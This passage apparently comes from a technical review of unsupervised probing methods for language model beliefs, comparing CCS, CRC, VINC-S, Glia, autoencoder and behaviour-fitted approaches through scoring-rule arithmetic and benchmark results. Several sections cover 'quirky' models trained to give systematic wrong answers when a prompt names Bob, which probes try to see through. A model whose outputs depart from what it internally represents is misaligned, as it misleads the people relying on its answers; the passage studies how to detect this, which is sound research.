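A probe trained to minimise its own entropy is rewarded for confidence whether or not its answers are correct. The entropy of the truth is fixed, but the probe can reduce its own entropy to zero by always outputting 0 or 1. A divergence term between the truth and the probe's output would penalise confident wrong answers, but this objective doesn't include one.

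A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score, computed from its own probabilities, matches its actual score. The expected and actual scores are both 0.25 for A and both 0.16 for B. C and D, which are not calibrated, both have expected scores of 0 but actual scores of 0.20 and 0.50. A probe's entropy is therefore a good guide to its accuracy if we already know that the probe is calibrated.

The CCS confidence loss, min{p, 1 − p}² for coherent outputs, has the same problem, but it isn't the entropy of any proper score. As Waghmare and Ziegel explain, such an entropy must be concave, which means that its value at the midpoint of two probabilities is at least the average of its values at those probabilities. The table checks this for probabilities of 0 and 0.5, with 0.25 as the midpoint:

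| Function | Average of the values at 0 and 0.5 | Value at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p), from the Brier score | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| min{p, 1 − p}², from CCS | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| min{p, 1 − p}^0.3, from Scoville and colleagues | 0.406 | 0.660 |

Concavity matters because extra information should not make a forecaster expect a worse score. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an event has a chance of 0 or 0.5. A forecaster who hasn't seen the coin should say 0.25, and one who has should say 0 or 0.5. If the CCS function were an entropy, the first forecaster would expect a loss of 0.063 and the second would have an average loss of 0.125, so seeing the coin would make the expected score worse.

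With an exponent of 0.3, the function is concave everywhere, so it is the entropy of a proper score. Used alone, this term still drove the probabilities to 0 and 1 in tests by Scoville and colleagues. Leaving out the divergence is therefore a more serious flaw than using a non-concave function.

### The guaranteed cost of incoherence

De Finetti also defended coherence in terms of accuracy. One set of probabilities dominates another if it scores better however the facts turn out. De Finetti showed that, under the Brier score, every incoherent set is dominated by some coherent set, and no coherent set is dominated by any other. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved this for every continuous, strictly proper score.

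Predd and colleagues give an example with two events, E and F, where E cannot happen without F. The probability of E should therefore be no higher than that of F. One forecaster gives E 0.6 and F 0.9, which is coherent. Another gives E 0.95 and F 0.55, which is not. The table adds up each forecaster's squared errors:

| What happens | Coherent forecaster | Incoherent forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both E and F | 0.17 | 0.205 |
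| Only F | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| Neither | 1.17 | 1.205 |

The incoherent forecaster does worse in every case, so we can recommend the coherent one without knowing what happened.

For a contrast pair, we can calculate exactly how much incoherence costs. Let y be 1 if "Yes" is correct and 0 if "No" is correct, and let p̃ be the averaged output that CCS uses to choose an answer. The sum of the squared errors for the two texts is

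2(p̃ − y)² + ½[p(x+) + p(x−) − 1]²

The second part is half the consistency loss. It is the same whichever answer is correct, and replacing the two outputs with p̃ and 1 − p̃ removes it. Hess and Levine describe the same idea for larger sets of statements, where the closest coherent probabilities always score better than the incoherent ones.

The consistency loss therefore measures a loss of accuracy, even though calculating it requires no labels. The first part, 2(p̃ − y)², depends on the correct answer. CCS replaces it with the confidence loss, which can lead training towards outputs that are guaranteed to be less accurate.

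One example is the best constant probe under the CCS loss, which outputs 0.4 for both texts. Whichever text is true, its squared errors sum to

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

The trivial probe's squared errors sum to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, against 0.52 for the constant 0.4, so the trivial probe is more accurate whichever answer is correct. The logarithmic score gives the same ranking, with losses of 1.39 for the trivial probe and 1.43 for the constant 0.4. But the CCS loss is lower for the constant 0.4, at 0.20 against 0.25. With equal weights on its two terms, CCS also ranks the earlier outputs of 0.8 and 0.1 above 0.85 and 0.15, whose squared errors sum to 0.005 less whichever answer is correct.

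No other pair of outputs dominates the trivial probe, because any pair that beats it when "Yes" is correct does worse when "No" is correct. The trivial probe is also the safest choice in the sense that its squared errors sum to 0.50 whichever answer is correct, while every other pair can do worse.

Dominance cannot exclude D's guesses either, because all four forecasters are coherent and nothing dominates a coherent forecast. Some coherent pair dominates each incoherent pair, but the trivial pair, 0.5 and 0.5, may not. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.3 have a total squared error of 0.10 if "Yes" is correct and 1.30 if "No" is correct. The pair 0.8 and 0.2 dominates them, with errors of 0.08 and 1.28. Whether 0.9 and 0.3 are better than the trivial pair depends on the correct answer, so coherence alone cannot determine which is better.

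### Calibrated but incoherent

Conversely, a calibrated set of probabilities can be incoherent. Matta and colleagues designed CoherenceBench, a benchmark for language models' confidence, around this point.

Their simplest example is a constant score, like the base-rate forecaster's. If 40% of a model's answers are correct, giving every answer a confidence of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated. But if the model gives three incompatible answers to the same question, their probabilities sum to 1.2. The score is also calibrated only on the full set of questions. Among the questions the model got wrong, it is 0.4 too high.

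CoherenceBench therefore has three groups of tests:

- Structural tests check the laws of probability. For example, confidence in the answer to a two-step question should equal the confidence in the first step multiplied by the confidence in the second step given the first.
- Faithfulness tests check that confidence stays the same when a question or answer is reworded.
- Usefulness tests measure calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

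Matta and colleagues ran their main experiment, which produced the earlier figures on two-step questions, on a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen. They compared agreement among 16 sampled answers with two direct measures: the probability the model stated and the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct.

| Average error | Stated probability | Probability of "True" | Agreement between answers |
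|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of different answers should sum to 1 | 5.06 | 4.13 | 0 |
| Two-step confidence should equal the product | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Calibration error | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

A sum can be wrong by 5 if the model gives six different answers and is almost certain of each. This extreme confidence also explains why the stated probabilities do so well on two-step questions, since 1 = 1 × 1. The agreement method passes the first test automatically because the shares of the 16 answers must sum to 1.

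Matta and colleagues describe widely used confidence measures as appearing well calibrated, but errors of 0.70 and 0.78 are very large, so these measurements are not examples of calibrated but incoherent confidence. The constant score and Kato's example are the evidence that such confidence is possible.

Matta and colleagues also call calibration "orthogonal" to coherence, based partly on smaller tests with 200 questions per task, but those results are mixed. Asking Llama-3-8B to reason step by step improved both calibration and coherence, reducing its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its error on two-step questions from 0.244 to 0.144.

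Calibration error and error on two-step questions moved in opposite directions when Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version further trained on human preferences. After this training, calibration error was lower, at 0.325 instead of 0.365, but error on two-step questions was 15% higher. The trained model's confidence was also higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, down from 59%. Its confidence was better calibrated but less informative, like that of a forecaster who always predicts the base rate.

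In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, a later version of the work, Matta, Naphade and Zou trained a model with a penalty for probabilities that a bettor could exploit. The model became more coherent than one trained on the Brier score, including on types of questions outside its training. Because the penalty targets coherence, this result does not show that the model's probabilities were more accurate.

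## What else can exclude the trivial probe?

Researchers have tried several replacements for the CCS confidence loss. Each excludes the trivial probe by adding information that negation consistency lacks, such as how much the answers should vary, what the activations contain, which answers are correct, or how the model acts. The replacements differ in whether they reward a probe for being more certain than its accuracy justifies.

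### Rewarding variance

The simplest replacement is Contrastive Representation Clustering (CRC), the principal-component method that Burns and colleagues tested alongside CCS. For each question, it subtracts the centred "No" activation from the centred "Yes" activation. It then finds the direction of length 1 along which these differences vary most, and answers each question according to whether its difference along that direction is above or below 0.

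CRC has no explicit consistency term, but EleutherAI, a research group, showed that it rewards consistency anyway. If z+ and z− are the positions of a pair's two texts along the direction, the variance of their difference is

Var(z+ − z−) = Var(z+) + Var(z−) − 2Cov(z+, z−)

The first two terms are large if the texts lie far from 0. The last is large if one text tends to be high when the other is low. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* calls the first two terms confidence and the last one consistency. The measure D from the contrastive eigenproblem keeps only the consistency term.

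Here are the values for the earlier questions about cats and snakes:

| Direction | Cat pair | Snake pair | Confidence part | Consistency part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 and −1 | −1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Animal | 2 and 2 | −2 and −2 | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Null space | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CRC chooses the direction with the highest total, and a direction that gives every text the same value gets the lowest possible total. CRC therefore avoids the trivial probe whenever any direction separates the two texts in some pairs. It also fixes the length of the direction, so increasing the weights cannot increase confidence. But its scores are not probabilities, and converting them requires a scale that the method does not provide.

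In the original experiments, CRC averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Burns and colleagues saw relying on variance as a drawback because variance depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling the activations along some direction and halving the weights that the next layer applies to them would leave the model's behavior unchanged but quadruple the variance along that direction.

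Their alternative, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups. It minimises

(variance among negative values + variance among positive values) / total variance

Multiplying all the values by 10 does not change this ratio. The average accuracy was about the same, at 70.2%, but on T0, the model left out of the averages, the search for two groups scored 79.0% and the principal component scored 65.3%.

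Both versions work best when about half the answers are yes. Suppose truth contributes 2 to the difference when "Yes" is correct and −2 when "No" is correct. With equal numbers of each, the variance is 4. If 90% of the correct answers are yes, the mean difference is 1.6, so centring leaves values of 0.4 and −3.6, and the variance falls to 1.44. A distraction with a variance of 2 would then be chosen over truth on the unbalanced questions, but not on the balanced ones.

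### Paraphrases and clusters

EleutherAI extended CRC with another property of truth, which is that rewording a statement should not change whether it is true. The method, VINC-S, scores a direction by a weighted sum of four quantities:

- the variance between questions, which should be high
- the covariance between the two texts of a pair, which should be negative
- the variance between paraphrases of the same text, which should be low
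- the distance between the average true and average false text, for any questions that have labels, which should be high

As with the contrastive eigenproblem, standard software can calculate the best direction without a random search. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for training probes, uses a version without labels by default.

Paraphrases alone would not exclude the trivial probe, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text gives every paraphrase the same output. The variance between questions is still needed to exclude it.

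EleutherAI tested VINC-S on "quirky" models, which it had trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. The researchers trained the probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on harder questions with Bob. Each probe's score was how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

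| Method | Score averaged over all layers |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference between the average true and false texts | 0.630 |
| CRC | 0.611 |

EleutherAI describes the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful, since all the differences were small. The researchers had expected variance not to help because it seemed unprincipled, but it turned out to be important. Paraphrases may have helped slightly. The covariance term, which encourages negation consistency, made the probes worse on average across all layers, and all the best settings left it out. One reason for caution is that the probes read activations at the answer word, where the models' special training had not taken place.

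Prominent distractions are a more serious problem for methods based on variance. With random words added to prompts about film reviews, CRC's accuracy on Mistral-7B was 51%, compared with 94% for a probe trained on labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes a partial remedy:

1. Average the two activations of each pair. One text is true and the other false, so the difference in truth largely cancels out, while a word that both texts contain remains.
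2. Sort the pairs into clusters using these averages.
3. Centre the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster, then train the probe as usual.

This raised CRC's accuracy to 81% and CCS's from 53% to 77%. The method works only if the clusters reflect the distraction and not the answer. If one cluster contained only positive reviews, every text in it that ended in "positive" would be true, and centring would remove everything those texts shared, including their truth. The paper also acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates, such as what a character in a text believes.

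### Confident answers that balance out

Another way to exclude the trivial probe is to ask for a firm answer to each question but a mixture of answers overall. John Bridle and colleagues proposed an objective of this kind in the early 1990s for training classifiers without labels. Let p be a probe's probability that the answer to a question is yes. The objective is to maximise

H(mean p) − mean H(p)

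where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy in bits. H is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The first term rewards an even mixture of answers and the second rewards certainty about each one. The result is the mutual information between the question and the answer, if we draw the answers according to the probe's own probabilities.

Two questions are enough to show what the objective accepts and rejects:

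| Probabilities of yes | H(mean p) | Mean H(p) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every constant probe scores 0. This improves on the CCS loss, which gives a constant output of 0.4 a better score than a constant output of 0.5.

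However, if the questions are "Are cats mammals?" and "Are dogs mammals?", the correct answers are 1 and 1, which score no better than the trivial probe. Answering yes to one and no to the other gets the highest score. The same happens in larger sets. If the correct answer to 90 of 100 questions is yes, a probe that gets all 100 right scores 0.47 bits. A probe that wrongly answers no to 40 of those 90 is right only 60% of the time, but it scores 1 bit because its answers are evenly split.

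If we knew that 90% of the answers were yes, we could reward an average output of 0.9 instead of 0.5. That would remove the bias, but we would need labels or some other source for the figure, and we still wouldn't know which answers were yes.

The objective also penalises uncertainty when it is warranted. A probe that gives one correct answer with full confidence and outputs 0.5 for the other scores 0.31 bits, and replacing the 0.5 with a confident guess can raise the score to 1 bit. Later work on regularised information maximisation added a penalty for complex classifiers, which discourages arbitrary splits of the data and limits the size of the weights. As with weight decay in CCS, the size of the penalty affects how confident the probe becomes.

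Mutual information and variance are closely related. If we replace H(p) with p(1 − p), the entropy that belongs to the Brier score, the objective becomes

mean p · (1 − mean p) − mean of p(1 − p) = Var(p)

so rewarding confident but varied answers is the same as rewarding the variance of the outputs. Both are measures of sharpness, which the four earlier forecasters make clear:

| Forecaster | Variance of outputs | Mutual information | Brier score (lower is better) |
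|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B: calibrated, 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| C: B's answers, stated with certainty | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| D: random answers, stated with certainty | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |

Both objectives reject A, as intended, but both also score D's guesses better than B's calibrated probabilities. No function of the outputs alone can distinguish C from D, because each outputs 1 for half the statements and 0 for the rest.

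In practice, a probe has to compute its outputs from the activations, which limits the outputs it can produce. Methods based on variance or mutual information therefore find some prominent feature, and they succeed when that feature is truth. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* warns that such methods may fail where human beliefs are consistent and prominent but wrong.

### Glia

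In Glia, the method already described, Scoville and colleagues train a small neural network with two hidden layers as the probe, using a confidence loss and a reward for entropy. They justify the entropy reward by the maximum entropy principle, which is to choose the most uncertain probabilities that fit what is known. But if all we know is that exactly one of two answers is correct, the most uncertain probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, which the confidence loss rules out.

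They measure uncertainty with Rényi entropy, a generalisation of the usual entropy. For two answers and their setting of α = 0.7, it is

H_α(p) = ln(p^α + (1 − p)^α) / (1 − α)

They give the confidence loss ten times the weight of the entropy term but do not specify how the entropy term combines different questions. If it applies to each question separately, the total loss for one question is

10·min{p, 1 − p}^0.3 − H_α(p)

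This is 7.4 at p = 0.5, 4.6 at p = 0.1 and 0 at p = 0, so the best output for every question is still 0 or 1. If the entropy term instead applies to the average output, it rewards a balance of answers, as H(mean p) does.

The network's design also affects how confident its outputs are. The last hidden stage keeps each text's value between −1 and 1, so the softmax outputs stay between about 0.12 and 0.88. Scoville and colleagues then stretch this range to run from 0 to 1. They point out that this does not change the answers, but it means a final output of 1 is a result of the stretching, not a probability of being right.

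Glia was much more accurate than CCS. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of correct cases that are flagged:

| Method and model | Sentiment | Contract clauses | Legal issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, Mistral-7B | 85.4 | 69.0 | 54.6 |
| Glia, Mistral-7B | 95.7 | 93.1 | 88.1 |
| CCS, Llama-3-8B | 57.6 | 51.2 | 52.1 |
| Glia, Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 79.8 | 78.3 |

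The loss accounts for only part of this gain. Glia also replaces uninformative answers with descriptions, such as "Right to audit" instead of "Yes". Scoville and colleagues tested each change on the contract questions by removing it. With Mistral-7B, restoring the CCS loss lowered the score from 93.4 to 92.1, while restoring the original answers lowered it to 86.5. With Llama-3-8B, the loss mattered more than the answers. The score fell from 80.1 to 69.6 with the CCS loss and to 75.7 with the original answers.

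These results use labels to decide which of the two groups of answers is "true". Glia can also make this choice by first training the probe briefly on the answer descriptions or on examples from the prompt. With Mistral-7B this worked almost as well, but with Llama-3-8B the score on legal issues fell from 78.3 to 51.2.

Glia trains nine probes and keeps the one whose outputs have the largest total distance from 0.5. This rule would select D's guesses over B's calibrated answers, as would choosing the CCS run with the lowest loss.

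### Rebuilding the activation

*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) requires the probability to help reproduce the activations. The method uses an autoencoder, in which one neural network, the encoder, compresses an activation into ten numbers, and a second, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the activation from them.

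Training alternates between two tasks. In the first, the decoder rebuilds the activation for an event, such as rolling a 5 on a six-sided die. In the second, the first of the ten numbers changes sign and the decoder must produce the activation for the complementary event, rolling any number other than 5. If the first number is z, the event has probability σ(z) and its complement has probability σ(−z), so the two always sum to 1.

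Suppose the encoder always set z to 0, which would give every event a probability of 0.5. Changing the sign of 0 has no effect, so the decoder would receive the same ten numbers for an event and its complement. If one entry of the activation were 3 for the event and 1 for the complement, the decoder's best output would be 2, with a squared error of 1 in both cases. With z = 1 for the event and −1 for the complement, the decoder could output 2 + z and make no error. The trivial code therefore increases the reconstruction error, although no term in the loss rewards confidence.

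Training also penalises codes that stray from a normal distribution centred at 0, which creates an opposing pull towards 0. If that penalty outweighed the gain from better reconstruction, the first number could still become uninformative.

Zhu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 1,728 questions about dice and their complements, using activations from Gemma-2-9b-instruct, and tested it on 480 new questions. Dice have known probabilities, so the researchers could check the results directly. Incoherence in this table is the average distance of the two probabilities' sum from 1, and the last column is the mean squared difference from the true probability:

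| Source of probabilities | Incoherence | Correlation with truth | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated answers | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated answers, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Autoencoder without the sign change | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |

The autoencoder was trained without labels, and its probabilities were clearly informative and much more coherent than the model's stated answers. But dividing each pair of stated answers by their sum made them just as coherent without any training, and neither method improved accuracy. The autoencoder's probabilities had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated answers, so there is little sign that it uncovered information missing from them. Letting the model consider both events in the same prompt and reason before answering improved coherence and accuracy.

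Without the sign change, no single number clearly represented probability, so Zhu and colleagues had to choose the one that differed most between events and their complements.

Reconstruction does not guarantee that z measures probability. If one question of each pair contained "other than", a z that only detected those words would change sign correctly and help the decoder. The method also has trouble with events whose true probability is 0.5. An even roll and an odd roll are equally likely, but their questions have different activations, so the decoder does better if z is not exactly 0. This tends to move the outputs for every question away from 0.5, though not all the way to 0 or 1.

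The size of z has no natural link to frequencies either. Zhu and colleagues converted z to a probability with a temperature of 5, the same value they had chosen for the strength of the penalty. A different temperature would have made the probabilities more or less extreme.

### Adding some labels

Labels add a penalty for confident errors, which these methods lack. A proper score on even some of the questions can distinguish C from D. It also excludes the trivial probe if the activations allow better predictions, so a separate reward for confidence is then unnecessary. Keeping that reward would still cause some overconfidence, as the sharpness reward did when added to the Brier score earlier.

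A few labels may not be enough to choose a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the dice experiment, Zhu and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the true probabilities. It was almost perfect on the training questions, but on new questions its predictions had a correlation of −0.13 with the true probabilities.

The tests on quirky models had better results. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) found that simple probes could recover the right answer to mathematics questions when the name "Bob" in the prompt made the model answer incorrectly, even on harder problems than those in training. A later version of the paper extended the tests to 12 datasets. The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which keeps the pairs from CCS but trains on labels instead of using the CCS loss.

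*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses probes trained on labelled statements, with outputs for true, false and neither. The statements covered the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Those labelled "neither" were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". After calibration, the three probabilities sum to 1, and Dies and colleagues use the highest to decide whether to count the model as believing a statement, disbelieving it or suspending judgement.

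This gives the probe a way to abstain, which a two-way probe lacks. But all the examples of "neither" contain invented names, so the probe could learn to recognise unfamiliar names. It might then treat a meaningful but unsettled question, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, differently from these examples.

Dies and colleagues also probed conditional statements of the form "Given x, P" in 12 language models. They checked four inequalities that the probabilities of x, P and the conditional must satisfy in a three-valued logic. For example, the conditional cannot be more likely to be true than P is. At most 0.21% of the pairs of statements satisfied all four inequalities exactly. However, the typical adjustment needed to satisfy them was only 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words.

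A probe that gave 1/3 to each of the three outputs for every statement and conditional would satisfy all four inequalities, so an uninformative probe would again look more coherent than the real ones by this test. Checking the probe against labels excludes it because it does no better than guessing.

Dies and colleagues mainly wanted to measure the stability of a belief P, defined as the share of other statements x for which P remains believable given x. They tested whether stability predicted behaviour by comparing beliefs that a model held with about the same probability. They asked the model about each belief, then objected three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average, but the effect was clearly positive in only 11 because most of the estimates were imprecise.

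### Using the model's behaviour

Behaviour can also replace labels as the main source of information. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), the question is whether one number per case can predict how a model responds to many different prompts. The study covers three kinds of case:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf
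- which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher average result

For each of 500 cases of each kind, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 responses. Three asked how likely the event was and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They then fitted a belief z between 0 and 1 for each case, assuming that the probability of a decision follows

logit P(decision) = a + b·logit(z)

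where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each type of decision has its own a and b, and b must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the decision more likely.

A probe that assigns a belief of 0.5 to every case would predict the same behaviour every time, so testing it against the model's behaviour would exclude it whenever the model treated cases differently. If the model did respond to every case in the same way, a constant belief would be a fair description of it. The test therefore avoids the problem of telling an uncertain model from a probe that measures nothing.

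Smolin and Wilder tested the beliefs by fitting them to some responses and predicting the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

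For the best models, the answer to a direct question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief fitted to all the other responses. Asking these models directly may be nearly as good as a more elaborate measurement.

Decisions alone cannot determine how extreme the beliefs are, although the method does not reward extreme beliefs for their own sake. Doubling every logit(z) and halving every b leaves the predicted decisions unchanged but turns a belief of 0.7 into 0.84. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the model's stated probabilities are centred on z. If a model's stated probabilities are more extreme than its beliefs, the fitted beliefs will be too extreme as well.

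Decisions with stated gains and losses could provide an independent scale. If a correct bet gains 4 points and a wrong one loses 1, someone maximising expected points should accept whenever the probability of being correct is above 20%. Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice as a bet, as a probability threshold and as a pair of losses for the two types of error. The strongest models came closest to the correct thresholds in all three versions. Weaker models often required a higher belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently, so their choices would give a different scale for each wording.

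A model's belief about a case can also change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and about half the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the chains of reasoning. A belief fitted to behaviour therefore depends partly on the text the model has just written, and a probe that reads a single activation might give different values before and after that text.

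Behaviour is least informative when a model's output differs from what it represents internally, which is the situation that motivated CCS. If a quirky model gave Bob's wrong answer in its stated probabilities and in all its decisions, a belief fitted to that behaviour would predict it perfectly but also be wrong. The labelled probes could still find the right answer in the same kind of model, but only because they were trained on questions with known answers.
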